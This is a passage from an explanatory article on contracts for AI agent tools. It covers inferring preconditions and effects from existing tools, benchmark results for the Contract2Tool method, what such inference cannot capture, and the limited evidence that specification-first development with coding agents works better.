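|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 kW | 1,000 kW | 500 kW | demand met | demand met |
| 600 kW | record missing | 400 kW | 200 kW short | insufficient evidence: A missing |
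| 600 kW | 0 kW, confirmed | 400 kW | 200 kW short | 200 kW short |

The ordinary version treats a missing record as zero and reports a shortage that may not exist. The distinction between "nothing there" and "could not look" is worth putting in any contract for a lookup, because the two call for different next steps. But the test is weak evidence for the method, because Song wrote both versions and chose the fault, and a developer could have added the same check to the ordinary version later. A longer example about product reviews uses figures that Song made up for illustration. Song says the most important next step is a controlled study with a real model.

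### A contract inferred from finished tools

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, work in the opposite direction. They start with existing tools and have a language model infer a contract for each one:

c = (R, E, ρ, k)

R is the set of facts that must hold before the call, E is the set the call makes true, ρ is a risk label, and k is an optional cost. The model receives some mix of the tool's name, description, schema, documentation and execution traces (records of the state before and after a call). Ordinary code then translates the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary and rejects anything invalid. A filter uses the finished contracts to show an agent only the tool it needs next.

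The experiment used 100 synthetic tools whose correct contracts were known. The table gives average scores across the models that inferred the contracts. F1 combines the share of inferred facts that were correct with the share of correct facts that the model found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Evidence | Preconditions, F1 | Effects, F1 | Risk label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% |
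| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% |
| Schema added | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Documentation added | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% |

Schemas and documentation made the preconditions almost perfect but the effects slightly worse. In a typical mistake, several models inferred from a calendar search tool's description that it produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event. Without that identifier among the effects in the contract, the filter has no basis for treating an update to the event as a possible next step.

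Small errors like these can stop a task. Babu and Iyer tested whether the filter would show the right tool at each step of the correct solutions. The filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of 283 steps when it used contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 had inferred from schemas or documentation. It showed no tool in 7.8% of steps and a wrong one in the rest. Adding traces raised the share of correct steps to 100%.

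With the best inferred contracts, four models completed an average of 98.0% of 102 tasks, compared with 99.0% with the correct contracts and 77.5% when given all 100 tools. Average token use fell from 26,172 to 2,528 per task. Claude 3.5 Haiku accounted for the whole difference in completion rates between inferred and correct contracts. Babu and Iyer left a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, out of these averages because it failed nearly every task even with the correct contracts.

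These results probably overstate how well the method works. The traces came mainly from correct solutions to benchmark tasks, so they were likely to contain the effects that such tasks need. The tools returned prepared answers, and the experimenters supplied the vocabulary in advance. The weak risk labels are more worrying outside a benchmark, because labels that are wrong a third of the time can't be used to decide which calls need approval. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review inferred contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share things.

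### What the old system cannot supply

The inferred contract also has no place for permissions, failure signals or idempotency. Traces could supply some of this, but only if the right events had happened. Suppose a shop's records contain a thousand successful refunds, none above 100 euros. There may be a rule against larger refunds, or perhaps nobody has asked for one. If no reply ever went missing, the records can't show whether repeating a request would pay the refund twice.

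Wang says that some semantics of a legacy system may need explicit input from its developers or from whoever sets the policy, such as the scope of idempotency, who has authority to do what, how to compensate for an action, and what evidence would prove a postcondition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about workflow engines, which run long tasks and resume them after a crash. The engine it describes couldn't infer the contract it needed from the old code.

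Another limit of inference is that even complete records show only what a tool does, not what it should do. A contract inferred from Railway's API before the PocketOS deletion would have correctly recorded that any valid token with access could delete a volume. Only someone who knew what the tokens were for could have identified that as a mistake. Writing the contract early helps mainly because the people who know the reasons are still around to ask.

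### What studies of specification-first work measure

An experiment to isolate the effect of order would give two groups the same tasks and the same contract clauses, but have one group write the clauses before the build and the other after. None of the studies of AI coding agents described here does this. Agarwal and colleagues call the evidence for specification-first development limited. The largest earlier study they list covers 88,052 pull requests (proposed changes to code), but it counts a request as specification-driven if it has features such as a linked issue or structured requirements. Other studies are small, including one of four projects and one of a course with 14 students.

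Most practitioners they interviewed found that specifications made agents more reliable, but couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same period. On Reddit, a team that had worked this way for months reported, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

*Spec-Driven Development* (2026) cites error reductions of up to 50% from human-refined specifications. That figure concerns the quality of a specification and doesn't measure the effect of writing it earlier.

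*Skeleton Coding* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It compares coding agents given different kinds of specification for the same program, including a prose design, function outlines, and outlines with preconditions and postconditions. But every agent receives its specification before it starts. The experimenters also generate each specification from a finished reference program, so it can include decisions that a developer writing the specification first would not yet have made.

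The closest experiments with human programmers compare writing tests before the code with writing them after. They are an imperfect match for contract-first work because a test covers only particular examples of what a contract states in general, and because a programmer can remember a rule that nobody wrote down.

Coding agents would make the missing experiment fairly easy to run. One group of agents would write the refund contract and then build the tool. The other would build the tool, write the contract and repair whatever failed it, with the same total budget. The experiment would then test both tools with the same lost replies and repeated calls. A fair version would also change a requirement halfway through, for instance by introducing the return fee, because half of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much work it takes to revise an early contract.
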